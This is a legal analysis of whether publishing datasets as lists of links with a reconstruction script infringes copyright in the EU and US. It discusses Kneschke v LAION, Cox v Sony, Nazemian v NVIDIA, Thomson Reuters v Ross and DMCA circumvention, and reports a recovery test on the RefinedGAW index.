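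As of late 2026, models trained only on text used with permission still lag slightly behind others with the same training budget and far behind the best current models. EleutherAI attributes the gap with FineWeb to the amount of text available, because a much larger pool can be filtered more strictly. If so, the gap should narrow as the pool of permitted text grows, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. EleutherAI also wants to rescan old library books with better software, which would improve the text but wouldn't add recent news.

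Another argument for publishing only text used with permission is that researchers need a shared corpus they can inspect, which is also the usual argument for releasing full text. They care more about knowing that the dataset will still be online next year than about a few points on HellaSwag.

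## Does publishing links and a script infringe copyright?

A dataset's creator normally has to copy news articles to label or filter them, even if the finished dataset holds only links. Making those private copies and publishing the links with a script are separate acts, and a court could find one lawful and the other not. German courts have considered the private copies in *Kneschke v LAION*, the best-known lawsuit over a link-only dataset. No court in Europe or the United States has ruled on whether publishing a text dataset as links and a script infringes copyright.

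### How LAION built its list of images

LAION, a nonprofit association in Hamburg, gives away LAION-5B, a table of 5.85 billion image addresses with a description of each image. Developers use it to train image generators. In April 2023 Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, found "heaps" of his photos in one of LAION's datasets, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION to remove them. LAION denied having copies and said it "only maintains a database containing links to image files".

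That was a fair description of the published table, but LAION had downloaded the images to make it. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, LAION started with an American dataset that already listed image addresses and descriptions. In the second half of 2021, it downloaded the images and used software to check whether each one matched its description, since the words attached to an image on a web page may have little to do with what it shows. LAION discarded the poor matches and kept the addresses and descriptions of the rest.

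Kneschke sued LAION over a single photograph and asked for an injunction against the copying. LAION had taken the photograph's preview image from a stock agency's website, which prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

### Three German courts on one download

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It agreed with Kneschke that downloading the photograph was reproduction. It rejected LAION's argument that the copy was only a fleeting by-product of a technical process, because LAION had downloaded the images deliberately to analyse them. But it accepted LAION's defence under Section 60d of the German Copyright Act, Germany's version of the research exception in Article 3 of the European directive. The court said building a dataset can be research if people will later use it to learn something. It found that Kneschke hadn't shown that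 a company controlled LAION or had preferential access to its results.

The regional court didn't decide whether Section 44b, the German version of Article 4, also protected LAION. But it suggested in passing that a ban written in ordinary language might count as a machine-readable opt-out, since software can increasingly interpret such sentences.

Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The higher regional court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), says that LAION could rely on both exceptions. The download met the definition of text and data mining because it was made for an automated comparison of the image with its description, which produced information about whether the two matched. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether training an image generator is also text and data mining.

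The court treated the agency's ban as Kneschke's own reservation because he had used the agency to market his pictures, but it found that the ban wasn't in the machine-readable form that Section 44b requires. According to CEPIC, Kneschke had failed to show that software in the second half of 2021 could read a ban written in ordinary language. Today's language models read such sentences easily, so the same ban might be valid against a crawl made in 2026.

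The higher court found that LAION's work counted as research because it was methodical, could be verified by others and aimed to produce knowledge later. The court didn't think it mattered that commercial developers may also use the dataset, because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. Under EU law, a copyright exception also may not unduly harm the rights holder's interests, and the court found no such harm.

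The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, leaving open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one image with one description at a time. LAION's lawyer called comparing images with their descriptions a textbook example of mining.

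German law has to follow the European directive, so Koch said the German court must refer any open question about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 9 September, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the German court as "poised" to do this. Its decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision could be a referral instead of a final judgment, and the European court usually takes more than a year to answer.

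### What the case leaves open for text

Kneschke objects to LAION's copying of his photograph, so the German courts don't have to decide whether LAION may publish a link to it. Hogan Lovells' summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, counts both creating and publishing the dataset as part of the research that the higher court recognised. That helps LAION qualify as a research organisation, but it isn't a ruling that publishing links is lawful. Koch made clear that the case doesn't depend on whether anyone later trained a model with the data. The case also doesn't decide whether someone who uses LAION's list may download the images again.

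A Munich court has ruled on text in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to an editor's headnote to the judgment (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), Section 44b covers copies made when creating training material but not copies made in training the model. This supports a text dataset creator's defence of their private copies, though the case has gone to appeal.

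The reasoning in *Kneschke* fits some text datasets better than others. Google's filters for C4 resembled LAION's check, because a program tested each page separately. Kneschke argued that mining requires analysing many works together. If a court accepted that, page-by-page filtering of text might not count as mining either, though deduplication perhaps would, because it compares pages with one another. The argument is hard to make under the German statute, which defines mining as automated analysis of "one or more" works. The directive's definition doesn't contain those words, so the European court has more room to agree with Kneschke.

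Hand-labelled datasets such as NewsQA and ProtestNews have a different problem, because people read the articles, and that isn't automated analysis. A dataset creator in the EU could reply that the labels are needed to train or test software that analyses text automatically, so copying the articles for annotators is part of the mining. That seems reasonable for a research project, but the rulings on LAION's fully automated check don't establish it.

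Newspapers are also more likely than Kneschke's agency to have reserved their rights effectively, because many already use robots.txt, which machines can read. A company must respect a valid reservation even if it plans to publish only links.

In the United States, whether the creator's private copies are legal depends on fair use. The most helpful precedent for a link-only release is *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), in which a federal appeals court allowed university libraries to copy whole books into a searchable database. For books still under copyright, a search showed only the page numbers where a term appeared, not the text. A dataset creator who copies articles and publishes only addresses and labels is doing something similar, however courts rule on copying for AI training. Copying articles from a pirate site would be harder to defend, because the HathiTrust libraries owned the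 books they scanned.

### When a link needs permission in the European Union

In *Svensson* (2014), the Court of Justice had to decide whether linking to news counts as communication to the public, which authors control under EU law. Journalists who wrote for the freely accessible website of the Swedish newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* had sued Retriever Sverige, which gave its customers lists of clickable links to articles.

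The court held that a clickable link is an act of communication, because it gives readers direct access to the article. But a link needs the rights holder's permission only if it reaches a "new public", meaning people the rights holder didn't have in mind when putting the work online. A newspaper that publishes an article on an open website is already addressing everyone on the internet, so a link reaches nobody new. Under the ruling, a link does need permission if it lets people get around a restriction, such as one that limits an article to subscribers.

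*GS Media* (2016) dealt with links to material that the rights holder had never released. GeenStijl, a Dutch news blog, had linked to leaked *Playboy* photographs on a file-hosting site. The court made the linker's liability depend on knowledge and profit:

- Someone who links without seeking profit normally infringes only if they knew, or ought to have known, that the source was unlawful. A notice from the rights holder can establish this knowledge.
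- Someone who links for profit is presumed to know, because the court expects a business to check what it links to. The business can try to rebut the presumption.

In *Renckhoff* (2018), the court explained why it treats a copy differently from a link. A German school had posted a pupil's presentation containing a photograph of Córdoba that the pupil had downloaded from a travel site. The school needed permission even though the photograph was free to view on that site. If the photographer removed it from the travel site, a link would stop working, but the school's copy would stay online. This difference is also the main legal one between releasing full text and releasing a list of live addresses.

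For a list of news articles, these cases suggest the following:

| Where the address leads | Likely result for the list's creator |
|---|---|
| A free article on the newspaper's own site | No permission needed, even if the creator is a company |
| An article that the server sends only to subscribers | No permission needed, because non-subscribers still can't read it |
| A web archive's capture, made without the newspaper's permission | Unclear; the creator's knowledge and profit motive may matter |
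| A full-text copy that someone posted unlawfully | Infringement if the creator knew or ought to have known; a company is presumed to know |

The archive row covers CNN/Daily Mail, XSum and Newsroom. *Svensson* gives less support for linking to these archived copies because the newspaper didn't put them online, and *Renckhoff* gives less because they may outlast the newspaper's own page. A university that publishes a list of links to these copies could argue that it seeks no profit and that the archive may have a legal basis for its copies. That argument gets weaker once a publisher writes to the university that the copies are unauthorised.

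A dataset creator who leaves out the text can also lose the benefit of doing so by linking to someone else's full-text copy. DeepMind, a Google company, links to Cho's copy of CNN/Daily Mail. If the publishers hadn't permitted that copy, DeepMind would need to rebut the presumption in *GS Media* that it knew the copy was unauthorized.

A file of web addresses may contain other text that a newspaper owns, such as the headlines in FakeNewsNet. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a Danish press-monitoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright can protect even an 11-word extract from an article if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The U.S. Copyright Office refuses to register titles and short phrases. A dataset creator who wants to publish the same file in the EU and the U.S. is safer including only the addresses and labels.

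None of these decisions concerns a program that downloads the listed articles. The nearest is *Filmspeler* (2017), about a Dutch trader who sold media players preloaded with software that linked to unlicensed films and television. The Court of Justice held that selling the players was a communication to the public. A publisher could argue that a reconstruction script also comes ready to use. But the trader's customers were watching material that the rights holders hadn't put online, and he advertised the players on that basis. A script with live addresses fetches articles from the newspaper's own site.

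The script also helps its user reproduce articles, and EU law largely leaves national courts to decide whether someone who helps another person make copies is liable. In any EU country, the script's author can cite Articles 3 and 4, which expressly permit some users to make those copies.

### The server test in the United States

Under American law, a person directly infringes copyright by doing something that only the copyright owner may do, such as copying an article or distributing copies of it. A web address is a fact about where an article is, so publishing the address neither copies nor distributes the article. When a user runs the script, the user's computer makes the copy, and a publisher would struggle to show that the script's author had made it.

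The leading decision on links is *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007). Perfect 10 sold photographs, and other websites had posted some of them without permission. Google's image search showed small versions stored on its own computers. When a user clicked on one, Google's page displayed the full-size photograph in a frame, but the image file came directly from the other website. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that a website displays a copy of an image only if its own computers store and send the file, a rule lawyers call the server test. Google had not displayed copies of the full-size photographs, because it had only told the user's browser where to find them.

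The court applied similar reasoning to distribution, since Google couldn't distribute full-size copies it didn't have. LAION made much the same argument when it told Kneschke that it kept only links.

Judges outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow its server test, and some in New York have rejected it. In *Goldman v. Breitbart* (2018), a federal judge held that news sites could infringe a photographer's display right by embedding a tweet that contained his photograph, even though Twitter's server supplied the image. Readers saw the photograph without clicking anything. A text file of addresses shows readers no part of any article, so rejecting the server test wouldn't by itself make publishing the file an infringement.

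### Contributory infringement after Cox v. Sony

A publisher would therefore probably accuse the script's author of contributory infringement. Before 2026, lower courts generally required knowledge of someone else's infringement and a material contribution to it. That test was dangerous for dataset creators because they know which articles are on their lists, and a script that downloads them is a substantial contribution.

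On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court adopted a narrower rule in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers whom it knew to be downloading pirated music. Cox had received over 163,000 infringement notices and disconnected only a handful of customers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). The Supreme Court reversed the verdict unanimously. It held that contributory infringement requires intent, and that a rights holder can show intent in only two ways:

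1. **Inducement.** The defendant actively encouraged people to infringe. The court had held in *Grokster* (2005) that a company was liable because it took active steps to promote its file-sharing program for copying music and films.
2. **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial lawful use. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the makers of the Betamax video recorder escaped liability because people could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later.

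The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that the Court's decision in favor of Cox makes it harder to sue technology companies that supply tools some people use to infringe. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority "seemingly rejected" the older test of knowledge plus material contribution. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to the majority's two grounds, because they thought earlier cases had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting.

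A reconstruction script has far fewer uses than an internet connection. If it only copies 10,000 listed news articles, its author can't point to lawful uses such as email or shopping. But copying a protected article isn't always infringement. If university researchers can rebuild the dataset under fair use, the script has a lawful use, and the second route fails as long as that use is substantial. It fails even if some companies run the script unlawfully, just as some Betamax owners made unlawful recordings. If every likely user would infringe, however, the script has no lawful use, and its author faces a serious risk of liability.

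Inducement depends more on how the author presents the script. If a project page says, "We can't share the articles for copyright reasons, but this script will download them for you," a publisher would argue that the author knew the copying was unlawful and told other people to do it. The author could reply that they left out the articles to avoid distributing them, and expected users to have their own legal basis for making a private copy. Instructions limited to lawful research would support the author, while advice on getting articles after publishers had demanded their removal would support the publisher.

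Publishing a list of addresses can become inducement, as a 1999 case shows. A federal court in Utah ordered the Utah Lighthouse Ministry, a group critical of the Mormon church, to take a church handbook off its website. The group then posted the addresses of three other sites that had the handbook and encouraged people to visit them. The court ordered it to remove the addresses too, at least until trial. The linked copies were unauthorised, unlike articles on a newspaper's own website.

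### The NVIDIA scripts

The ruling on facts closest to a reconstruction script came in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, six weeks after *Cox*. Book authors are suing NVIDIA over its language models. They also object to scripts in its NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for training such models, because the scripts automatically downloaded and prepared the Pile for NVIDIA's customers. The Pile included the pirated books in Books3.

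NVIDIA (2026) argued in a court filing that the download was an optional setting in a general toolkit, and that a customer would have to modify the script to use it. It added that the authors hadn't accused it of ever marketing the framework as a way to get copyrighted material. On this view, NVIDIA resembled Cox, which supplied a general service and left customers to decide how to use it.

On 5 May, Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory infringement claim against NVIDIA. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) says that he accepted both routes to liability from *Cox*. Writing and distributing code to download the copyrighted files could be inducement, because advertising is only one example of encouragement. For the second route, he considered the scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit, and the plaintiffs alleged that the scripts had no purpose except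 to speed up infringement.

Tigar's ruling means that publishing code can lead to liability, and that a dataset creator can't protect a script by packaging it with more general software. But Tigar had to assume that the authors' allegations were true, and Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that they still have to prove them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the two sides until 12 February 2027 to finish gathering factual evidence. *Nvidia Accused of Seeding Pirated Books via BitTorrent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the authors filed a revised complaint on 24 November accusing NVIDIA of distributing pirated books itself.

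NVIDIA's scripts also differ from most scripts for news datasets. NVIDIA's fetched a finished collection that included pirated books, so the authors could plausibly argue that downloading it had no lawful purpose. A script for ProtestNews fetched articles one at a time from the newspapers that had published them. A script that downloads someone else's unauthorised full-text copy would be closer to NVIDIA's.

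Tigar did dismiss the claim of vicarious infringement, which requires the defendant to profit from an infringement that it could have stopped. NVIDIA controlled its own tools but, on the facts alleged, couldn't stop customers from obtaining the Pile. The authors also hadn't shown that access to the Pile attracted customers. Tigar allowed them to amend the claim. A university that posts a free script would be an even less likely target, because it earns nothing from the downloads and doesn't control what users do with the code.

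A creator who receives a complaint should still take it seriously. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a case from the same spring in which a photographer said that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices. The court let the photographer's contributory claim proceed despite the *Cox* decision, partly because Cox itself had at least tried to discourage infringement. If a publisher objects to particular articles, deleting those articles' addresses from future versions is an easy way for the creator to avoid a similar accusation.

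### The best argument on each side

Publishers can argue that releasing links and a script amounts to releasing the full text in two steps. The dataset's creator chooses the articles, knows they are under copyright and writes a program to copy them so that users will end up with the text. If the creator may not hand out 10,000 copies, it seems odd that they may hand out a program that makes those copies on request. The two kinds of release are most alike when the script runs automatically, because users may hardly notice that they are downloading anything from a newspaper.

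The creator's best reply is that copyright law deliberately treats private copying and public distribution differently. Both the European mining exceptions and American fair use can excuse a private research copy without excusing a public download. A creator who publishes a script is relying on that distinction, not evading it. If the script fetches articles from their live addresses, the newspaper can also stop further downloads by taking the articles down, and this kind of control mattered to the European court in *Renckhoff*.

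The reply is convincing for a research dataset that links to free articles on newspapers' own sites, and publishing only its list of links carries little risk in Europe or the United States. The reply is much less convincing for a script that fetches pirated copies, or one that a company promotes to customers who have no legal basis for copying the articles.

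## What the person who rebuilds a dataset is liable for

A link-only release leaves the copying to its users. Someone who runs a reconstruction script on 10,000 news links makes 10,000 new copies, and under American law each one is a direct infringement unless the user has permission or a defence. A publisher suing the user doesn't have to prove intent, as it would if it sued the script's author for contributory infringement. A student who didn't notice that the script was downloading newspaper articles has still copied them, and an honest mistake affects only the damages.

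A publisher that registered its work in time can claim statutory damages instead of proving a loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the user infringed wilfully. At the lowest rate, 10,000 articles would cost $7.5 million. But the statute counts a compilation as a single work, so if the articles came from 2,000 registered newspaper issues, a court might award as little as $1.5 million. Courts must waive statutory damages for a nonprofit university that reasonably believed its copying was fair use, but a company gets no such waiver.

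### Training copies and pirated sources

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on copying for AI training in the same week of June 2025. Both cases concerned books, and both developers had downloaded pirated copies.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assessed each kind of copy separately. He held that training language models on the authors' books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning it served a new purpose instead of replacing the books. He also allowed Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a permanent general library. He held that this wasn't fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

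Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. The sum shows how much using pirated copies can cost a developer, but a settlement sets no precedent.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria instead considered the downloads together with the training they were for, and the pirated source didn't by itself defeat Meta's defence. Meta won because the 13 authors had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria said better evidence could change the result, since a model can flood a market with competing works, and he suggested that news might be especially vulnerable. File-sharing software usually uploads pieces of a file while downloading it, and he left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others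 this way.

The two rulings give a user who trains a model on rebuilt text a reasonable defence, but they differ on where that text may come from. If a script fetches a pirated collection, Alsup's approach could make the user liable for the download even if the training was lawful. A script that downloads articles from newspapers' own sites avoids that problem, but its user hasn't paid for the articles, whereas Anthropic had paid for its printed books. Neither judge decided whether a copy of an article that anyone can read for free counts as lawfully acquired.

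### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, became the first US appeals court to rule on copying for AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal research search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. To train it, Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. The contractor took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in an opinion.

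Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that copyright protected the 2,243 headnotes at issue and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair.

Ross had argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only public court opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the court's response. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the court found that Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best", even with the training step. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Ross had taken a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated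 each as a complete work. The same reasoning would apply to news articles, so a user who rebuilds 10,000 of them gains little by pointing out that the newspaper has published millions.

Rights holders and their critics disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that chatbot developers have reason to be nervous. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Mills reads the ruling too broadly in saying that training is now unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court stressed that Ross's program was not generative, and it based its holding on Ross's plan to compete directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a very similar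 purpose. Copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The user's liability therefore depends heavily on what they do with the rebuilt text. A company that rebuilds a news dataset to develop its own news search service looks much like Ross. A linguist who studies how reporters use quotations doesn't, and neither does a laboratory that uses the articles to test reading comprehension, although publishers would have a stronger argument about market harm if they could license the articles as a test set.

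### Bypassing technical barriers

A publisher can also sue over how the user got to the text. Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and a court can award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. This claim is separate from infringement, and some courts have refused to accept fair use as a defence to it, so a user whose copying was fair use could still be liable for the bypassing. The statute also bans supplying tools made mainly for bypassing such measures, so an author who writes a paywall bypass into a reconstruction script risks liability too.

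The best examples so far come from video datasets. Microsoft researchers released HD-VILA-100M in 2021 as a list of YouTube addresses with the start and end times of about 100 million clips. Panda-70M, which researchers at Snap released in 2024, draws on the same collection and adds captions to about 70 million clips. Neither release includes the videos, so a developer has to download them from YouTube, which normally lets people watch a video but not save the file.

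YouTube creators have sued several companies that they say did this. Their complaint against Snap names HD-VILA-100M and alleges that Snap got around YouTube's protections to download the videos for commercial training.

Judges have let at least three of these suits continue. Snap must face the scraping claims against it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). In October a California judge refused to dismiss the case against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that the judge found the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that at least some of YouTube's protections were bypassed. A New York judge ruled similarly in the case against Runway, a company that makes video generators, as Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reported in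 early November. No court has yet found any of the three companies liable.

Other defendants have raised objections that could also help people who rebuild text datasets. Apple argued in July 2026 that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the DMCA, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. The statute forbids bypassing a measure that controls access, but not one that only prevents copying. Since anyone can watch a public YouTube video, a defendant can argue that YouTube's measures only prevent copying.

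Amazon told a Seattle court that the creators' case was "entirely speculative" because they had failed to connect the company to certain datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. Creators can see which videos are on a public list of links, but not who downloaded them. A laboratory that names the dataset in a research paper supplies much of that missing evidence.

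For news, the risk depends on what the script does to get the article. Ignoring robots.txt is probably not circumvention. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim of this kind by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, comparing the file to a sign that asks visitors to keep off the grass. A script that breaks encryption or defeats a login is an obvious target for a circumvention claim. The hard cases are in between, such as a script that disguises itself as a search engine's crawler because the newspaper shows search engines the full article. Canadian news publishers included circumvention claims in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026, according to Mills, so courts may soon rule on more claims involving text.

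American university researchers have an exemption from section 1201 for text and data mining, but it is of little use for news datasets. It covers electronic literary works that the university owns or has licensed without a time limit, and a newspaper subscription usually ends when the university stops paying.

### Breaking a website's terms

Many newspapers' terms of use forbid automated downloading. In the United States, these terms bind a user who had fair notice of them and agreed to them, as a subscriber does by ticking a box. Someone who downloads free pages with a script that never displays the link to the terms at the bottom probably hasn't agreed, although anyone who has already received a letter about the terms will find it harder to claim they didn't know about them.

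A publisher's contract claim may also fail if a court finds that it is really a copyright claim, because federal copyright law overrides such contract claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected on this ground a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms of service by copying lyrics. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. Courts disagree about which contract claims copyright law overrides, so users can't rely on this defense.

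Breaking the terms can also weaken a fair use defence. According to Brinsa, Ross tried to get into Westlaw with a law firm's credentials after learning that this would violate Westlaw's terms, and a Ross employee posed as a lawyer working alone. The Third Circuit said this conduct counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. For a university, the more immediate danger may be that a database company will notice thousands of automated downloads and cut off the whole campus.

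In the EU, website terms that forbid text mining can't stop a university from mining under Article 3 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, but they bind a company that accepted them and relies on Article 4.

### Opt-outs made after the original crawl

Article 4 of the European directive doesn't specify when a company must check for opt-outs, and no European court appears to have decided whether an opt-out made after the original crawl binds someone who rebuilds the dataset later. It very probably does, because the exception covers acts of copying and each run of the script is a new act.

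Suppose a dataset creator copied a newspaper's report on a school closure in May 2022, and the newspaper first reserved its rights against text and data mining in August 2023. The creator's copy was lawful when made, and the creator may keep it for as long as the mining requires. A company that runs the reconstruction script in December 2026 makes a new copy after the reservation, so it can't rely on the creator's permission. The Hamburg appeal court's reasoning in *Kneschke v LAION* supports this view, because the judges considered what software could read in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

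A company should therefore check for reservations each time it runs a script, and save what it finds with the date. The dataset creator's assurance that the sites had no opt-outs isn't enough. *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), an analysis from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes a rapidly rising number of rights holders who have opted out of AI training.

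Archived pages are a harder case. If the script fetches a 2022 capture, the company might argue that the captured page carries no reservation and that the newspaper's current robots.txt applies only to visits to the newspaper's own site. The newspaper could answer that it has reserved its rights in the article, wherever a copy is stored. Its argument is stronger if the company knew about the reservation, but the directive doesn't settle the point.

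### The Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google*

Even without an opt-out, a company needs Article 4 to cover its use of the articles. The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union may clarify what Article 4 covers. The claimant, Like Company, runs several Hungarian websites. It says Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the answers.

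On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended that the Court decline to answer the training questions in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026). He reasoned that nothing shows Google trained on the articles in the case, and that training isn't an "online use" under the press publisher's right. His opinion advises the judges before they deliberate but does not bind them.

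He nevertheless discussed training in case the Court wanted guidance. In his view, training involves reproducing the works, but the TDM exception generally permits those reproductions. He concluded that the three-step test doesn't require a narrower reading of the exception. That test limits every copyright exception to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

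His approach helps people who rebuild datasets for training, and it is broader than the Munich ruling on song lyrics, which excluded copies made during training. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training isn't reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns instead of storing the text. This disagreement matters less to someone running a reconstruction script, because the script saves the full articles to disk before training starts. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* makes the more relevant argument that collecting lawfully accessible text for a training corpus is itself text and data mining.

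When discussing the chatbot's answers, Szpunar also considers it unlawful to get around an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, to reach an article. This is reported in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Articles 3 and 4 both require lawful access, so a user who does this would probably be unable to rely on the exception, whatever the purpose of the mining.

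The judges may follow him and leave the training questions unanswered. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) gives 2027 as the earliest likely date for a judgment.

### The same 10,000 links, rebuilt by three users

Suppose a dataset lists 10,000 addresses that all still work. 7,000 lead to free articles with no rights reservation. Another 2,000 lead to free articles whose publishers have added a valid machine-readable opt-out since the original crawl. The last 1,000 lead to articles that the server sends only to subscribers. Three users run the script for text and data mining.

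| User | Deciding rule | 7,000 free articles | 2,000 opted-out articles | 1,000 subscriber articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US university | Fair use | Probably lawful for research | Probably lawful for research | Needs a subscription; its terms may forbid the script |
| German university | Section 60d, based on Article 3 | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful with a subscription |
| Company in Germany | Section 44b, based on Article 4 | Lawful | Needs permission | Needs a subscription and no opt-out |

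**The US university** would rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. Its nonprofit research purpose and its use of a private server both help its defence. The 2,000 opt-outs don't remove that defence, because fair use doesn't depend on the owner's consent. If the university bypasses the paywall for the other 1,000 articles, it could face a claim of $200,000 to $2.5 million under section 1201, even if a court accepts its research as fair use.

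The German university is in the safest position. It has a clear right to copy 9,000 of the articles, and the rest if it subscribes. But it must use them for scientific research, and it can't break through a technical barrier on its own. German law requires publishers to give researchers with lawful access the means to use the exception, so the university has to ask the publisher.

The company can copy 7,000 articles but must license or leave out the 2,000 with opt-outs. The same would apply if the German university gave it the rebuilt files, because the university's research exception doesn't pass to recipients.

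If the company made its copies on a server in Virginia, American law would govern the copying, and the company would have to defend all 9,000 free articles as fair use. *Bartz* would help its defense if it was training a general language model, but a competing news service would be harder to defend because of *Ross*. The company still might not escape European opt-outs entirely. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and lawmakers meant this to apply wherever the training takes place. Bruegel calls this very contentious, because copyright law normally doesn't apply across borders.

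## How much of a dataset can be rebuilt

The 10,000 links in the last example all worked, but most real lists soon lose some as websites close, publishers reorganise their archives and authors delete their work. Researchers have recovered from 5 percent to more than 80 percent of a collection in published tests. The result depends on how old the links are, what they point to and how exact a copy the user needs.

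### RefinedGAW, an index of 122 million documents

The German Academic Web is an archive of university websites. About twice a year since 2012, its crawler has visited the sites of German institutions that award doctorates, starting from roughly 150 domains. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, turned 26 of these crawls, the latest from June 2025, into 122 million distinct documents with 314 billion tokens. In October 2026 they released an index of the documents but not their text.

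Their reason was legal uncertainty. They write that Europe's copyright exceptions for text and data mining leave the conditions for keeping and redistributing a curated corpus "considerably less settled" than the conditions for mining it. They cite Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviews with European projects and the precedent of LAION-5B.

Each record in the index gives a document's address, its capture dates, labels for subject and quality, and an identifier that is a hash of the archived text. A companion tool downloads the live page, extracts the text and checks it against the hash. The tool also follows the site's current robots.txt, because website owners had no machine-readable way to refuse text mining during most of the years the crawls cover.

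On 3 August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried the tool on 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs. They drew half of each sample at random from the top tenth of the index by quality score and half from the rest, then weighted the results to represent the whole index. All percentages below are shares of all sampled records.

| Result | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| The tool downloaded the file | 36% | 40% |
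| It extracted text from the file | 29% | 40% |
| The text closely resembled the archived version | 9% | 25% |
| The text was identical to the archived version | 5% | 8% |

The resemblance score was the number of distinct runs of five consecutive words that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. A score of 0.8 or more counted as close. A 100-word text has 96 such runs. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so 91 of 101 are shared and the score is 0.90. Three scattered changes bring the score below 0.8. This threshold is strict for a short page, but most web pages missed it by a wide margin. Outside the top-scoring tenth, the median score among pages that still yielded text was 0.28.

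At these rates, a user who rebuilt the whole index would get about 36 million documents with text, about 6.5 million of them identical to the archived versions. That is plenty of academic prose for training a model, but it would differ from the corpus that Idahl and colleagues analysed.

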